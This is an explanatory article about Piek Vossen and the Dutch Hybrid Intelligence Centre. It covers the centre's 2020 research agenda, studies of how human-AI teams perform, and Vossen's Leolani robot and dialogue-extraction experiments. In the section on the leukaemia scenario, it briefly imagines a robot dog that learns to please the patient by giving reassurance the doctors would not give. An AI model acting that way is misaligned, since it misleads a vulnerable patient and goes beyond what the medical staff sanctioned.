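# Piek Vossen and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

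## What is the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, and what is Piek Vossen's part in it?

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research consortium that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) can work with people and adapt to them instead of replacing them. Its members use "hybrid intelligence" to mean combining human and machine intelligence to extend human abilities and reach goals that neither could reach alone. The Dutch research council, NWO, funds the centre through a ten-year grant awarded in August 2019. Frank van Harmelen, professor of computer science at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU Amsterdam), leads the centre. Piek Vossen, professor of computational lexicology at the same university, was one of the main co-applicants for the grant.

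### The grant and the consortium

The centre's money comes from Gravitation, a Dutch government programme that pays groups of leading researchers to do fundamental research together. The education ministry leaves the selection to NWO. In the 2019 round, six programmes shared more than 100 million euros, and the University of Groningen (2019) put the hybrid intelligence award at 19.0 million. The same university described it as nearly 20 million in *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), and TU Delft rounded it to 20 million. Spread evenly over ten years and six universities, 19 million is a little over 300,000 euros per university per year, enough for a few junior researchers at each and little else.

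The six founders are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. This is presumably why Maaike de Boer, a hybrid AI researcher at the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions seven universities in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026). The project held its kick-off meeting on 2 December 2019. Its headquarters are on the VU Amsterdam campus, and it has working locations at the other founding universities.

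PhD students and postdocs, hired in successive rounds, do most of the Centre's daily research. The Dutch academic job site AcademicTransfer advertised the 27 positions in the first round under the heading *Why build AI systems that replace people*. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, the slides for a talk given about halfway through the grant, van Harmelen counted 30 people in the first cohort (2020 to 2023) and 20 in the second (2023 to 2026), with 25 more about to start for 2025 to 2028. Vossen is one of about fifty faculty members also involved in the Centre, so results attributed to it are usually other people's work.

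The members divide the work into four research lines, and VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* gives the aim of each. The collaborative line is about software agents that work with people, with each side aware of the other's strengths and limits. The adaptive line deals with changes in the world and in the make-up of the team. The responsible line makes ethical and legal concerns part of the design from the start. In the explainable line, people and machines must be able to tell each other what is happening and what their goals are, which goes beyond the usual demand that a machine explain its output.

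### Assisting a person instead of automating the task

A machine that automates a task does it without the person, while one that assists does part of the task and leaves the rest, usually including the decisions, to the person. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* reports that Catholijn Jonker of Delft and Leiden, another co-applicant, compared assistance to a sheepdog that adds to what a shepherd can do. The comparison is good because the dog is better than the shepherd at part of the job and still works towards the shepherd's goal.

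Van Harmelen argues for the second aim partly by pointing to the record of the first. His slides, *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, open with a 2016 statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that medicine should stop training radiologists, and with press forecasts from around that time of fully self-driving cars. They also include Elon Musk's 2015 guess that full autonomy was about three years off. These forecasts were too early, but that doesn't show that replacement is impossible or the wrong aim.

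VU Amsterdam makes a more general argument in *Gravitation project*. Computers remember everything and find patterns in large amounts of data, while people empathise and pick up subtle cues from context, so neither can simply replace the other. But this argument depends on a list of machine weaknesses, and such lists quickly become outdated. One of the supposed machine strengths was also doubtful from the start. The university describes computers as "unaffected by bias", yet Vossen's own laboratory studies bias in language models and ways to correct it. The case for assistance seems stronger when it concerns who should set the goals and answer for the outcome, since making machines more capable doesn't settle that.

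Surgeons at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam bought a digital microscope on a robotic arm, with voice recognition and instrument tracking, but it couldn't collaborate with them. In 2020 the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called the possibilities endless. Two years later he told van Harmelen, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it." The microscope had no representation of the surgeon's plan or the next step in the operation, so it couldn't prepare for either.

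A human assistant manages this through theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. It comes in levels. A first-order thought is "the surgeon wants a closer view", and a second-order thought is "the surgeon believes that I know which view is needed". Van Harmelen cites 2013 work by de Weerd and colleagues, who found that second-order reasoning helps in competitive, cooperative and mixed situations. Software agents that reason at deeper levels also gave people better support in negotiations. At Groningen, researchers vary how much information a computer has about its opponent or teammate in a video game, and van Harmelen reports that it plays better the more information it has about its opponent. The negotiation result is more relevant to the Centre because it concerns helping people rather than playing against them.

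### Vossen's formal role

VU Amsterdam's *Gravitation Grant recipient Frank van Harmelen* names Vossen as "one of the main co-applicants". The University of Groningen's announcement lists van Harmelen as main applicant and Maarten de Rijke, Jonker, Max Welling, Rineke Verbrugge and Vossen as co-applicants. Vossen is a co-founder of the Centre only in the sense of having been one of these five co-applicants. VU Amsterdam's staff profile, *prof. dr. PTJM Vossen*, also lists Vossen as a principal investigator, one of the senior researchers who direct the project's work, for 2020 to 2030. Vossen also co-wrote the consortium's research agenda, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which has 26 authors.

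Vossen joined the consortium as a linguist from the Faculty of Humanities. Vossen's chair is in computational lexicology, which builds knowledge about words in a form that computers can use. Much of Vossen's career went into wordnets, databases that group words with the same meaning and link the groups by relations such as "a dog is a kind of animal". Vossen worked on EuroWordNet, which built wordnets for several European languages. Vossen also founded the Global WordNet Association in 2000 and presided over it until 2024. From 2001 to 2009, Vossen was chief technology officer of Irion Technologies, whose products included search across languages and early dialogue systems.

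A knowledge graph is closely related to a wordnet. It stores facts by linking entities through named relations. A wordnet links "tea" to "drink", and a knowledge graph can also link a particular person, Anna, to tea by the relation "likes". Vossen's European project NewsReader built something close to a knowledge graph from newspapers. Its "History Recorder" program processed each day's news and recorded what had happened, when and where, and who was involved.

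A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use it to converse and to carry out tasks. In a knowledge graph, one can find the entry about Anna, correct it, and see where it came from if the builders recorded the source. A language model has no such entry, because what it has learned is spread over a great many numerical weights. However, it can handle almost any sentence a person types, which hand-built stores of knowledge never achieved.

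### The Spinoza Prize and the robots

In June 2013 NWO gave Vossen the Spinoza Prize, the highest Dutch award in science, for research on how computers can understand language. ChemistryViews reported that each of that year's three winners received 2.5 million euros for research of their own choice. In VU Amsterdam's *NWO Spinoza Prize winner Piek Vossen*, he said that researchers were learning, piece by piece, how computers can interpret facial expression, tone of voice, choice of words and context, and that he expected someone to put the pieces together at some point.

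Vossen used the prize for five projects under the title "Understanding of Language by Machines", some of which tried to get a robot to understand language. CLTL's *Make Robots Talk* dates the first round of this robot work to 2017–2019 and the second to 2020–2024. So Leolani, the conversational robot that came out of it, is older than the Centre. The second round overlapped with the Centre's first years, but it was also a Spinoza project, the fifth, according to VU Amsterdam's *Make Robots Talk and Think*. Because the two programmes shared people and ideas, it is easy to credit the Centre with work that Vossen's prize paid for.

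### The Centre's work in Vossen's laboratory

Vossen founded the Computational Linguistics & Text Mining Lab (CLTL) at VU Amsterdam in 2006 and now leads it with Antske Fokkens, who also signed the 2020 agenda. A 2020 vacancy on AcademicTransfer loosely described the lab as "embedded" in the hybrid intelligence project. The post was for a PhD on news recommendation under Fokkens and Suzan Verberne of Leiden, and its link to the Centre was the chance to collaborate with researchers elsewhere in the country.

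The clearest example of the Centre's work under Vossen is Selene Báez Santamaría's doctoral research, which Vossen supervised from March 2020 to December 2024. Báez Santamaría had already spent two years on the Spinoza project, teaching a Pepper robot (a commercial humanoid about the height of a child) to learn from open conversation. This meant combining speech and object recognition with a store of knowledge, and recording the source of each piece of knowledge. The PhD took the same problem into a new setting, studying how people and AI agents exchange knowledge through dialogue while they work on a task together.

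The papers from those years show both lines of Vossen's involvement. Some came from within the lab. Vossen was first author of a 2024 paper, written with Báez Santamaría and others, on a conversational agent that builds a structured diary so that others can monitor how a person is functioning. Another paper, from 2025, dealt with extracting facts from dialogues. Other papers involved researchers elsewhere in the consortium. Báez Santamaría co-wrote a 2024 article on support for people with diabetes with Bernd Dudzik, who had been a postdoc with Hayley Hung of TU Delft, and his colleagues. The grant was meant to make this sort of joint work possible, though one student's publication list can't show how common it was.

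Like much of its field, the CLTL lab now builds and uses large language models. It also studies their hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones.

### Where the Centre stands

By December 2023 the first group of PhD students had nearly finished. In I/O Magazine (2023), a Dutch computer science quarterly, Hung called the creation of a community the most important result so far. Bart Verheij of Groningen described a more concrete result from his work with the PhD student Cor Steging. They wrote a formal model of the Dutch legal rule that defines a tort, a wrong for which the victim can claim damages, then generated example cases from it to train a machine-learning system. Because they had written the model themselves, they could check whether the system had learned the rule. The system mostly gave the right answers but had not discovered the rule's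 structure.

That experiment is useful because a test that only counted correct answers would have missed the fault. Verheij concluded that machines couldn't yet do such work by themselves and that people had to stay involved. The first claim holds for the systems of the time. But human involvement helps only if people can inspect the system's reasons, because a person who sees only the answers would miss the fault too.

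ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and the two researchers disagreed about what it meant for the programme. Hung thought hybrid intelligence lay mostly beyond such models, in problems with little data and in the subtleties of particular social situations. Verheij called the models a game changer and considered a conversation with ChatGPT already a form of hybrid intelligence, since the user still has to think. Verheij's view of what the models can do has held up better, but counting any exchange with a chatbot as hybrid intelligence stretches the term so far that it's hard to say what it excludes.

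The Centre reached its halfway point around 2025. In VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* van Harmelen described three applications. The team wants a system that brings people with diabetes, doctors, nurses and pharmacists into one conversation, whereas most existing apps only press the patient to change. It is also working with the Rotterdam microsurgeons on a camera that understands medical language. The third application is a research assistant for every stage of a study, from the literature review to the write-up. At one time the stated goal was a published paper with a computer as co-author.

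Progress on these is uneven. In 2023 *I/O Magazine* called the surgical assistant "still music of the future", and at the halfway point van Harmelen was still describing what the surgeons would like to have. Others developed a research assistant sooner. Van Harmelen acknowledged that Google DeepMind had moved faster than expected with an AI program that collaborates with scientists, and added that AI could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments. AI systems have since done both. The consortium hires a few dozen junior researchers at a time and was never likely to be first. Its better chance is probably the diabetes work, where the hard part is getting several people with different roles to understand each other.

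The Centre has had more visible success in gathering a field around its subject. It started the conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which was first held in Amsterdam in 2022 and later in Munich, Malmö and Pisa. The fifth edition took place in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026. FARI's *HHAI2026* names the organisers as FARI, which is a Brussels AI institute, and the city's two main universities, so the series no longer depends on its Dutch founders to host it, though they still take part. VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026) reports that Chiara Natali organised a workshop on frictional design, the deliberate use of small obstacles that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Tommaso Zendron presented work on AI that passes information between people in healthcare with their consent. User Centric Data Science's *People* shows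 that one of Zendron's co-authors, Joséphine Mélot Chesnel, is a current PhD candidate of the Centre and works in VU Amsterdam groups other than Vossen's.

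## What does the 2020 research agenda ask for?

Vossen and 25 co-authors published the agenda in the journal *Computer* in August 2020. It grew out of the Centre's grant proposal, according to *2020 best paper award from computer* (2022), a notice from IRLab, co-author Maarten de Rijke's research group. So the paper is partly a plan for work that NWO had already agreed to fund, and outsiders can judge the consortium's work against it.

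### What counts as hybrid intelligence

Akata and colleagues use the Centre's usual definition of hybrid intelligence, which includes achieving "goals that were unreachable by either humans or machines alone". If that is an aim, the definition covers almost any system built to help people, but if it is a condition, the definition covers only systems that have been checked and shown to do what neither partner could do alone.

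*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) requires that people and machines carry out the task collectively, achieve better results than either could have reached separately, and keep improving by learning from each other. Its example is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from expert human games and later showed professionals moves they hadn't considered. The 2020 agenda calls for machines that learn from people, but its definition of hybrid intelligence doesn't require people to learn anything in return.

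*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the third requirement would exclude most systems that use both kinds of intelligence. A user of Teachable Machine, for instance, trains a program to sort images or sounds but learns nothing new. A research centre in Denmark adopted all three requirements anyway because people often define the term loosely, according to Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence*. The requirement of better results seems the one worth keeping, since researchers can measure it. Mutual learning looks dispensable, because an assistant that made operations safer would be worth having even if the surgeon learned nothing from it.

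### The argument for mixed teams

The argument starts from human weaknesses in dealing with pandemics, climate change and scarce resources. People handle probabilities badly, think in the short term and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Akata and colleagues want machines that challenge such thinking without taking over the decisions. Machines were ahead of people in pattern recognition, optimisation and many reasoning tasks, but behind in general knowledge, common sense, collaboration, adapting in the middle of a task, following norms and explaining themselves. Akata and colleagues also warn that users will overestimate the range of a narrow system and give it tasks it can't do, so human experts have to stay involved.

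"Narrow" is no longer a good description of large language models, which have broad general knowledge. The warning about overestimating a system still applies, perhaps more so now that a system can sound competent on any subject.

In a 2020 essay, van Harmelen added that machine intelligence may turn out as different from human intelligence as an aeroplane is from a bird, so using one to replace the other makes little scientific sense. This argument depends less on what machines can't do. The difference makes collaboration promising, but it doesn't rule out replacement. A machine can take over a task without doing it the way a person does, just as aeroplanes carry messages that pigeons used to carry.

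### The questions about conversation

The agenda contains 21 research questions: five each on collaboration, adaptation and explanation, and six on responsibility. The ones closest to Vossen's field are about collaboration and explanation.

Some of the collaboration questions are about how to negotiate, make agreements, plan and delegate in a team, and what changes when whole groups of people and software agents work together. Researchers had long built software that divides up tasks and tracks plans, but commonly used systems handled only teams of software agents. People react differently from agents when something unexpected happens, and they won't always take orders from a program.

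Another question is how to give a machine a theory of mind that it can use to plan with people. Earlier simulations had shown that second-order reasoning helps, but few researchers had studied it in mixed groups of people, robots and software. Akata and colleagues suggest that an agent could also use such reasoning to find anomalies in its own state of mind. For example, if a nurse seems to believe that a robot has already delivered a message, the robot might check whether its own record is wrong.

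The agenda also asks how partners can use shared experience to establish common ground, meaning what both know and know that they both know. After two people have cooked together, "the small pan" needs no further description. A machine can use such shorthand only if it remembers the episode and who was there. Shared experience is also meant to help a team resolve uncertainties and conflicts, adjust its goals and correct its actions.

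The remaining collaboration question is about messages that combine words with facial expressions and gestures. Much of the existing research treated each task separately and assumed that the system had read these signals correctly. One system the agenda discusses, by She and Chai (2017), learned physical tasks from a person's instructions and allowed for errors in its perception, but it managed only very basic actions and didn't treat the person as a partner.

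Explanation is also part of conversation. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else, and they expect one or two causes. Van Harmelen's 2020 slides on the agenda give the example of a dropped cup. "Because I dropped it" is enough of an explanation, and adding the earth's mass and air resistance would be correct but useless. The cause worth mentioning depends on what the listener already believes, so a machine needs some theory of mind to explain well.

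The 2020 research agenda asks how to fit explanations to a user's needs and abilities, what types of explanation help, and how to judge their quality. It also asks how people and machines can build shared representations of the world and of the machine's problem-solving. According to the agenda, much of the earlier work studied how users responded to explanations but not whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they described how the algorithm had actually decided. Van Harmelen's slides distinguish a faithful explanation from a "rational reconstruction", which justifies a decision without necessarily showing how the system reached it.

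That distinction complicates another of the questions, how to communicate explanations so that they improve the user's trust. A fluent justification can raise trust in a wrong answer, so more trust is only good if users also get better at noticing mistakes. Akata and colleagues thought the evidence consistently showed that explanations improved both, but later results were more mixed.

### Adapting while staying safe

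The 2020 research agenda argues that nobody can fix a system's abilities before people start using it, because a mixed team's tasks, preferences and members change. Researchers had solved parts of this problem, such as following a user's changing preferences or adjusting a robot to its surroundings. But no approach combined these with learning from dialogue, and none reasoned explicitly about which way of learning suited the situation.

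Three of the five questions follow directly: how a system can learn from interaction with people, including complex feedback; how it can cope with change without relearning everything; and how it can adjust its own way of learning. The other two are about control: how a learning system can respect legal, ethical and safety limits that people have written as explicit rules, and how to combine the flexibility of machine learning with the precision of symbolic knowledge, such as knowledge graphs.

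Akata and colleagues admit an "inherent tension" here. A system that keeps learning can learn something harmful, so its designers have to restrict what it may learn. Van Harmelen's slides describe three ways to do this:

- The designers can put a penalty in the score that the system learns to maximise, which amounts to "preferably don't do this".
- They can write a fixed rule, "never do this".
- They can restrict what the system tries out while learning, "don't try this".

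Each has an obvious weakness. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and a system that isn't allowed to try something can't discover that it's useful.

Adaptation also makes decisions harder to trace. If a system's data, settings and concepts have all changed since it gave a piece of advice, inspecting it now won't show why it gave that advice. The agenda concludes that the system must record these changes and be able to explain them to different kinds of users. A log of past conversations meets only part of this requirement, because the system's way of interpreting them may also have changed.

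The six questions on responsibility come in two groups. The first, "ethics in design", asks how developers should include ethical, legal and societal considerations, how they can verify a system's behaviour, and how to measure its performance on these points. The second, "ethics by design", covers systems that reason about such matters themselves. It asks what new concerns these systems raise, how to keep them aligned with human values in use, and what new techniques mixed teams need. According to the agenda, developers still lacked good ways to turn an abstract value such as privacy into a concrete requirement, and most existing approaches neglected the group setting. One proposal was to let users tell the system their norms while it runs. Van Harmelen points out that even this assumes there is a moral theory that someone can encode.

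### A robot dog for a teenager with leukaemia

The 2020 research agenda outlines three scenarios. In one, a small robot helps a teacher and a therapist support a child with learning difficulties. In another, a research assistant finds out within a day that a promising compound failed in earlier tests. In the third, which involves the most conversation, a robot dog stays with a teenage leukaemia patient day and night through several long hospital admissions. It answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule, passes harder ones to the medical team, explains medical terms and advises the specialists on the patient's mood.

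Suppose the teenager asks whether the next round of chemotherapy will be worse than the last. The collaborative challenge is for the dog to recognise that this isn't a question about the schedule and decide who should answer it. In the scenario, the dog considers each staff member's discipline, knowledge and rapport with the patient, so it needs a model of the staff and of how the patient feels about them. If the doctor's answer includes "neutropenia", a shortage of certain white blood cells, the explainable challenge also arises. The dog remembers what it has explained before, so a patient who learned the word in March needs at most a reminder in May.

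Over those months the treatment, the staff and the patient's mood all change, and the dog has to adapt. If it learns from the patient's reactions, it may learn that cheerful answers please the patient and start giving reassurance that the doctors wouldn't give. A rule against discussing the patient's chances would help only when the dog recognises that a question is about them. And if it gives outdated diet advice after a change of treatment, the staff will need to know what information it was using at the time.

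The reports on mood show the responsible challenge most clearly. Akata and colleagues don't discuss whether the teenager has agreed to these reports or can tell the dog something in confidence. The hospital would have to settle both questions before bringing the dog onto the ward.

The authors write that early versions of all three scenarios had been tested, but they call the results preliminary. They cite a 2019 study in which Ligthart and colleagues compared ways for a robot to get acquainted with a child, using 75 children aged 8 to 11. Some of the robot's behaviours worked much better than others, but getting acquainted is a small part of keeping someone company through months of treatment.

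### Vossen's share, and the paper's reception

The 26 authors appear in alphabetical order, with Vossen second to last. The paper lists their job titles and contact details but not who wrote what. The passages on dialogue, common ground and multimodal messages fit the expertise of Vossen, who was already building conversational robots by then. But several co-authors, including Fokkens, Christof Monz and Koen Hindriks, also worked on language or on robots that interact with people.

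The reference list includes work by Hung, Balliet, Grossi, Verbrugge and Verheij, which may indicate who contributed to some of the passages, but none of its 22 entries names Vossen. Vossen's influence on particular questions is therefore only a reasonable guess.

The IEEE Computer Society gave the paper the 2020 Best Paper Award for *Computer*. The University of Twente's research portal lists 347 Scopus citations for Akata and colleagues. Van Harmelen told VU Amsterdam that the topic had gained momentum partly because of the paper. That may be true, but ChatGPT must have drawn many more researchers to the subject. Citations can't show whether the paper's central premise is right.

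### Do mixed teams beat their best member?

When VU Amsterdam announced van Harmelen's grant, it described the goal as "hybrid teams that perform better than people or computers separately". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), working elsewhere, tested how often this happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

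The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

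Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat both people and AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. The combination showed losses on tasks that involved choosing between options and a small average gain on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain was too uncertain to count as established.

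The same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, which were nearly all new and all about generative AI. The pattern was the same as in 2024. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The researchers' checks of the agents' work were small, but a large error would be unlikely to reproduce the 2024 result so closely.

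The update is also relevant to the agenda's confidence in explanations. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, but in 2026 they found that human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone by more when the AI provided explanations. They ran many such comparisons without correcting for the number, so this result still needs to be confirmed.

These results are awkward for the Centre, and they may become more so. The 2024 analysis found losses when the AI was the stronger partner, which will happen more often as AI improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a study of seven clinical datasets, describes a similar "dominance trap" when the AI performs very well. Its results suggest that a gain from working together depends on people knowing when their own judgement is unreliable, and on the person and the AI making different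 mistakes.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses, where groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone because they made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This supports the premise that people and AI can do better together, but pooling diagnoses doesn't require a machine that understands the people it works with.

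Most of these experiments arguably didn't test what the agenda proposed. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, whereas the agenda proposed a team whose members model each other and divide the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion, though in the 2026 update a division of labour was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that people or AI can't do alone, which are the tasks in the agenda's definition. They concluded that researchers should look for better ways to combine people and AI.

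Some members of the consortium have studied what a well-designed team would look like. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) asked 50 hybrid intelligence researchers which properties of good human teams also apply to mixed ones. Their co-authors include Grossi and Jonker, who also signed the agenda. The study identified seven main qualities, which participants in design competitions used to develop and analyse 48 scenarios. This shows that designers find the list relevant, but not that teams with these qualities perform better.

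In a 2026 interview for Thriving on Overload, *Davide Dell'Anna on hybrid intelligence, guidelines for human-AI teams, calibrating trust*, Dell'Anna added that a team's success also includes its members' satisfaction and how well they work together over time, which short experiments miss. That is fair, but the grant promised better performance. If every disappointing result can be attributed to bad design, the premise can't be tested.

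*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives better evidence for the reply. It analyses how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% alone, and people working with it scored higher than 71%. The weaker model got 39% alone but still raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. In a separate dataset, where people received the AI's advice but couldn't discuss it, they did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference.

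Riedl and Weidmann also scored how far people's messages took account of what the AI knew. People with higher scores did better when working with the AI but not when working alone, which fits the agenda's emphasis on theory of mind. The scores come from the messages themselves, so they may partly reflect skill at writing clear prompts. They also concern only the human's theory of mind. The researchers concluded that people were adapting to the AI while the AI wasn't yet adapting to them, but both models in the study were old by 2026. It is still unknown whether a team does better when the machine also has a theory of mind, as the agenda proposes.

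## How does Vossen's group try to make a conversation explainable?

Vossen's group tries to make a conversation explainable by having the program keep a record of it that people can inspect. The program breaks down what people say into separate facts, stores each fact with its source, and searches the record for something to ask about next. A user who wants to know why the program raised a subject should be able to find the answer in that record. The group first built this into the robot Leolani.

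### Leolani and its "theory of mind"

Leolani runs on a Pepper robot. In *Leolani*, Vossen, Baez and colleagues (2018) connected ready-made software for recognising faces, objects and speech to a knowledge graph that they call the robot's "brain".

In their main example, Lenka tells the robot that Bram is laughing, but sounds surprised and unsure. Selene says firmly that Bram isn't laughing. The program stores a single claim, "Bram is laughing", and attaches two perspectives to it, Lenka's hesitant affirmation and Selene's confident denial. If Lenka then agrees with Selene, the program adds Lenka's denial and keeps her earlier statement, so the graph shows that she changed her mind. The program can also add evidence from the camera, such as a sad expression on Bram's face.

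The robot's "theory of mind" amounts to a record of what each person claims and with what attitude, and it treats no claim as simply true. In a sample conversation, Bram asks whether the robot believes what Lenka said about where she comes from. The program searches Lenka's statement for doubt or denial, finds none and answers, "I believe her." The reply is easy to explain only because "believe" here means no more than that the search found no doubt or denial.

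### From an utterance to the next question

Suppose Karla tells the robot, "I live in Paris."

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and face recognition identifies the speaker.
2. A parser finds the subject, predicate and object and replaces "I" with the speaker's name. The result is the triple "Karla, live in, Paris".
3. A word list supplies the perspective. "Never" marks a denial, "might" lowers the certainty, and "like" signals a positive sentiment.
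4. The program stores the claim in the graph, together with the perspective, the speaker and the utterance it came from.
5. It runs a set of hand-written searches to see how the new fact relates to what is already there.
6. It picks one of the results and turns it into a sentence, using rules.

The parser in the second step used a small hand-written grammar. Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019) explain in *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world* that they preferred this to a neural network for transparency.

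They call the results of the searches "thoughts". A gap is a missing fact that the program has reason to expect. Its list of concepts includes the rule that people live in cities and have favourite interests, so it asks a question when it has neither on record for a new acquaintance. An overlap is a shared property. If Karla and Tom both live in Paris, the robot can ask Karla whether she knows him. A conflict occurs when two claims can't both be true, such as that Karla was born in France and that she was born in Japan, or when one person denies exactly what another has affirmed.

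The graph is also an episodic memory, because it groups what the robot heard and saw on one occasion under a date and a place. This prevents some false conflicts. If Tom says "this is my chair" in one office and Karla says it in another, the program assumes there are two chairs.

One new fact can produce many thoughts, and a robot that asked about every gap in its knowledge would never stop asking questions. The 2019 version favoured recent information and facts about the person it was talking to, and otherwise chose at random. It could report conflicting information but not resolve it. By then it had collected 296 statements from 26 people in 164 test conversations, and the group had not yet measured their quality.

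### Does the speaker have kids?

*Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the program has to work out. It quotes an exchange in which one person asks another about having kids and gets the answer "No, I sadly do not". The question supplies "have kids", and the answer supplies the denial and the regret. Together they give the triple "speaker1, have, kids", with a polarity of −1 (denied), a certainty of 1 and a sentiment of −1.

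Now add an invented second speaker, Anna, who tells the system the next day that speaker1 does have kids. The graph would still hold one claim, but with two perspectives:

| Claim | Source | Polarity | Certainty | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speaker1, have, kids | speaker1, first conversation | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| speaker1, have, kids | Anna, second conversation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The search for conflicts would find that Anna has affirmed what speaker1 denied. The robot could then tell Anna, "Speaker1 told me there were no kids. Are you sure?" It could also wait and ask speaker1. If Anna had said "I have kids", the subject would be different, so there would be no conflict.

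The question is easy to trace, but asking it may be unkind. Speaker1 was sad about the answer, and a tactful person would hesitate before bringing it up again. The graph records this sentiment, which the robot could use to decide against asking, but the 2019 definition of a conflict does not include sentiment.

Certainty is harder to interpret than the table suggests. In another of the 2024 examples, someone asked about living in New York replies that "the city is too busy and loud". The researchers record this as a denial that the speaker would like living there, with a certainty of 0.5. The speaker sounds quite sure about the city, but the listener can't be sure that the complaint means no. If the graph uses one number for both kinds of doubt, nobody can tell from it later whether the value reflects the speaker's hesitation or the system's interpretation.

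### How well did the extraction work?

People wrote the triple about kids by hand, but a working system has to extract such triples automatically, and every later step depends on extracting them correctly. The 2024 study, funded by both the Spinoza grant and the Centre, tested how well several programs could do this.

The first test had 331 single utterances: 88 statements, 63 yes/no questions, 66 questions with words like "who" and "where", 86 statements on topics such as family and work, and 28 that expressed an attitude. The second had 179 three-turn dialogues from existing collections of written conversations. Three of the researchers annotated the dialogues. On a pilot set, their agreement on whole triples was 0.773, where 1 means that two annotators marked exactly the same triples, so people also disagree about which facts a dialogue expresses.

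Vossen and colleagues compared five approaches. The first was their own grammar of 12 rules. The second used patterns from spaCy, a general-purpose parser, and the third was Stanford OpenIE, an extractor designed for encyclopedia-like text. For the fourth, they trained two versions of BERT, an early language model, on their annotated dialogues. For the fifth, they prompted Llama 3.2, a large language model, with ten examples. The scores below are percentages, and "elements" counts subjects, predicates and objects separately.

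| Method | Statements: whole triples | Statements: elements | Yes/no questions: whole triples | "Who/where" questions: whole triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 51.14 | 67.05 | 46.03 | 31.82 |
| Multilingual BERT | 45.45 | 69.32 | 38.10 | 16.67 |
| ALBERT | 27.27 | 47.73 | 38.10 | 18.18 |
| Llama 3.2 | 12.50 | 34.47 | 12.70 | 15.15 |
| spaCy patterns | 11.36 | 34.85 | 15.87 | 3.03 |
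| Stanford OpenIE | 0.00 | 27.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best score for whole triples, 51.14, means that the grammar got 45 of the 88 statements right. The researchers had tuned the grammar to this test set, and they describe its score as an upper limit. All the methods had the most trouble with the predicate.

Llama's score probably understates its performance. The prompt told it to remove words like "can" and "might" from the predicate, but many of the expected answers keep them, as in "might-come". The prompt's sample answers also use "I" as a subject where the test expects the speaker's name. Unless the researchers converted Llama's answers afterwards, it lost points for following the prompt. Conventions seem to have affected other results too. The grammar got all 13 statements about locations right and every other method got none, while no method got a whole triple right for activities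 or for family and friends.

Only the BERT models could take several turns into account. The better one, multilingual BERT, got 3.29% of whole triples and 37.36% of elements right. It scored 4.26%, or about 2 out of 47, on explicit "no" answers, the category that includes the example about kids. It did worst (1.28%) when it had to work out what a word like "it" referred to.

The model scored much higher on perspectives, at 66.50%, but this is less impressive than it looks. The researchers annotated only denial and uncertainty in these dialogues, which speakers often mark with an obvious word. The score was exactly 66.67% in five of the seven categories, which suggests the model was mostly getting the default values right.

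### Extraction since 2024

These scores come from small models from 2024 or earlier. Vossen and colleagues left it to later work to prompt Llama with whole dialogues, and they expected better prompts to help a great deal. A current model would almost certainly do far better than 3.29% on the same 179 dialogues, though there seems to be no score for one.

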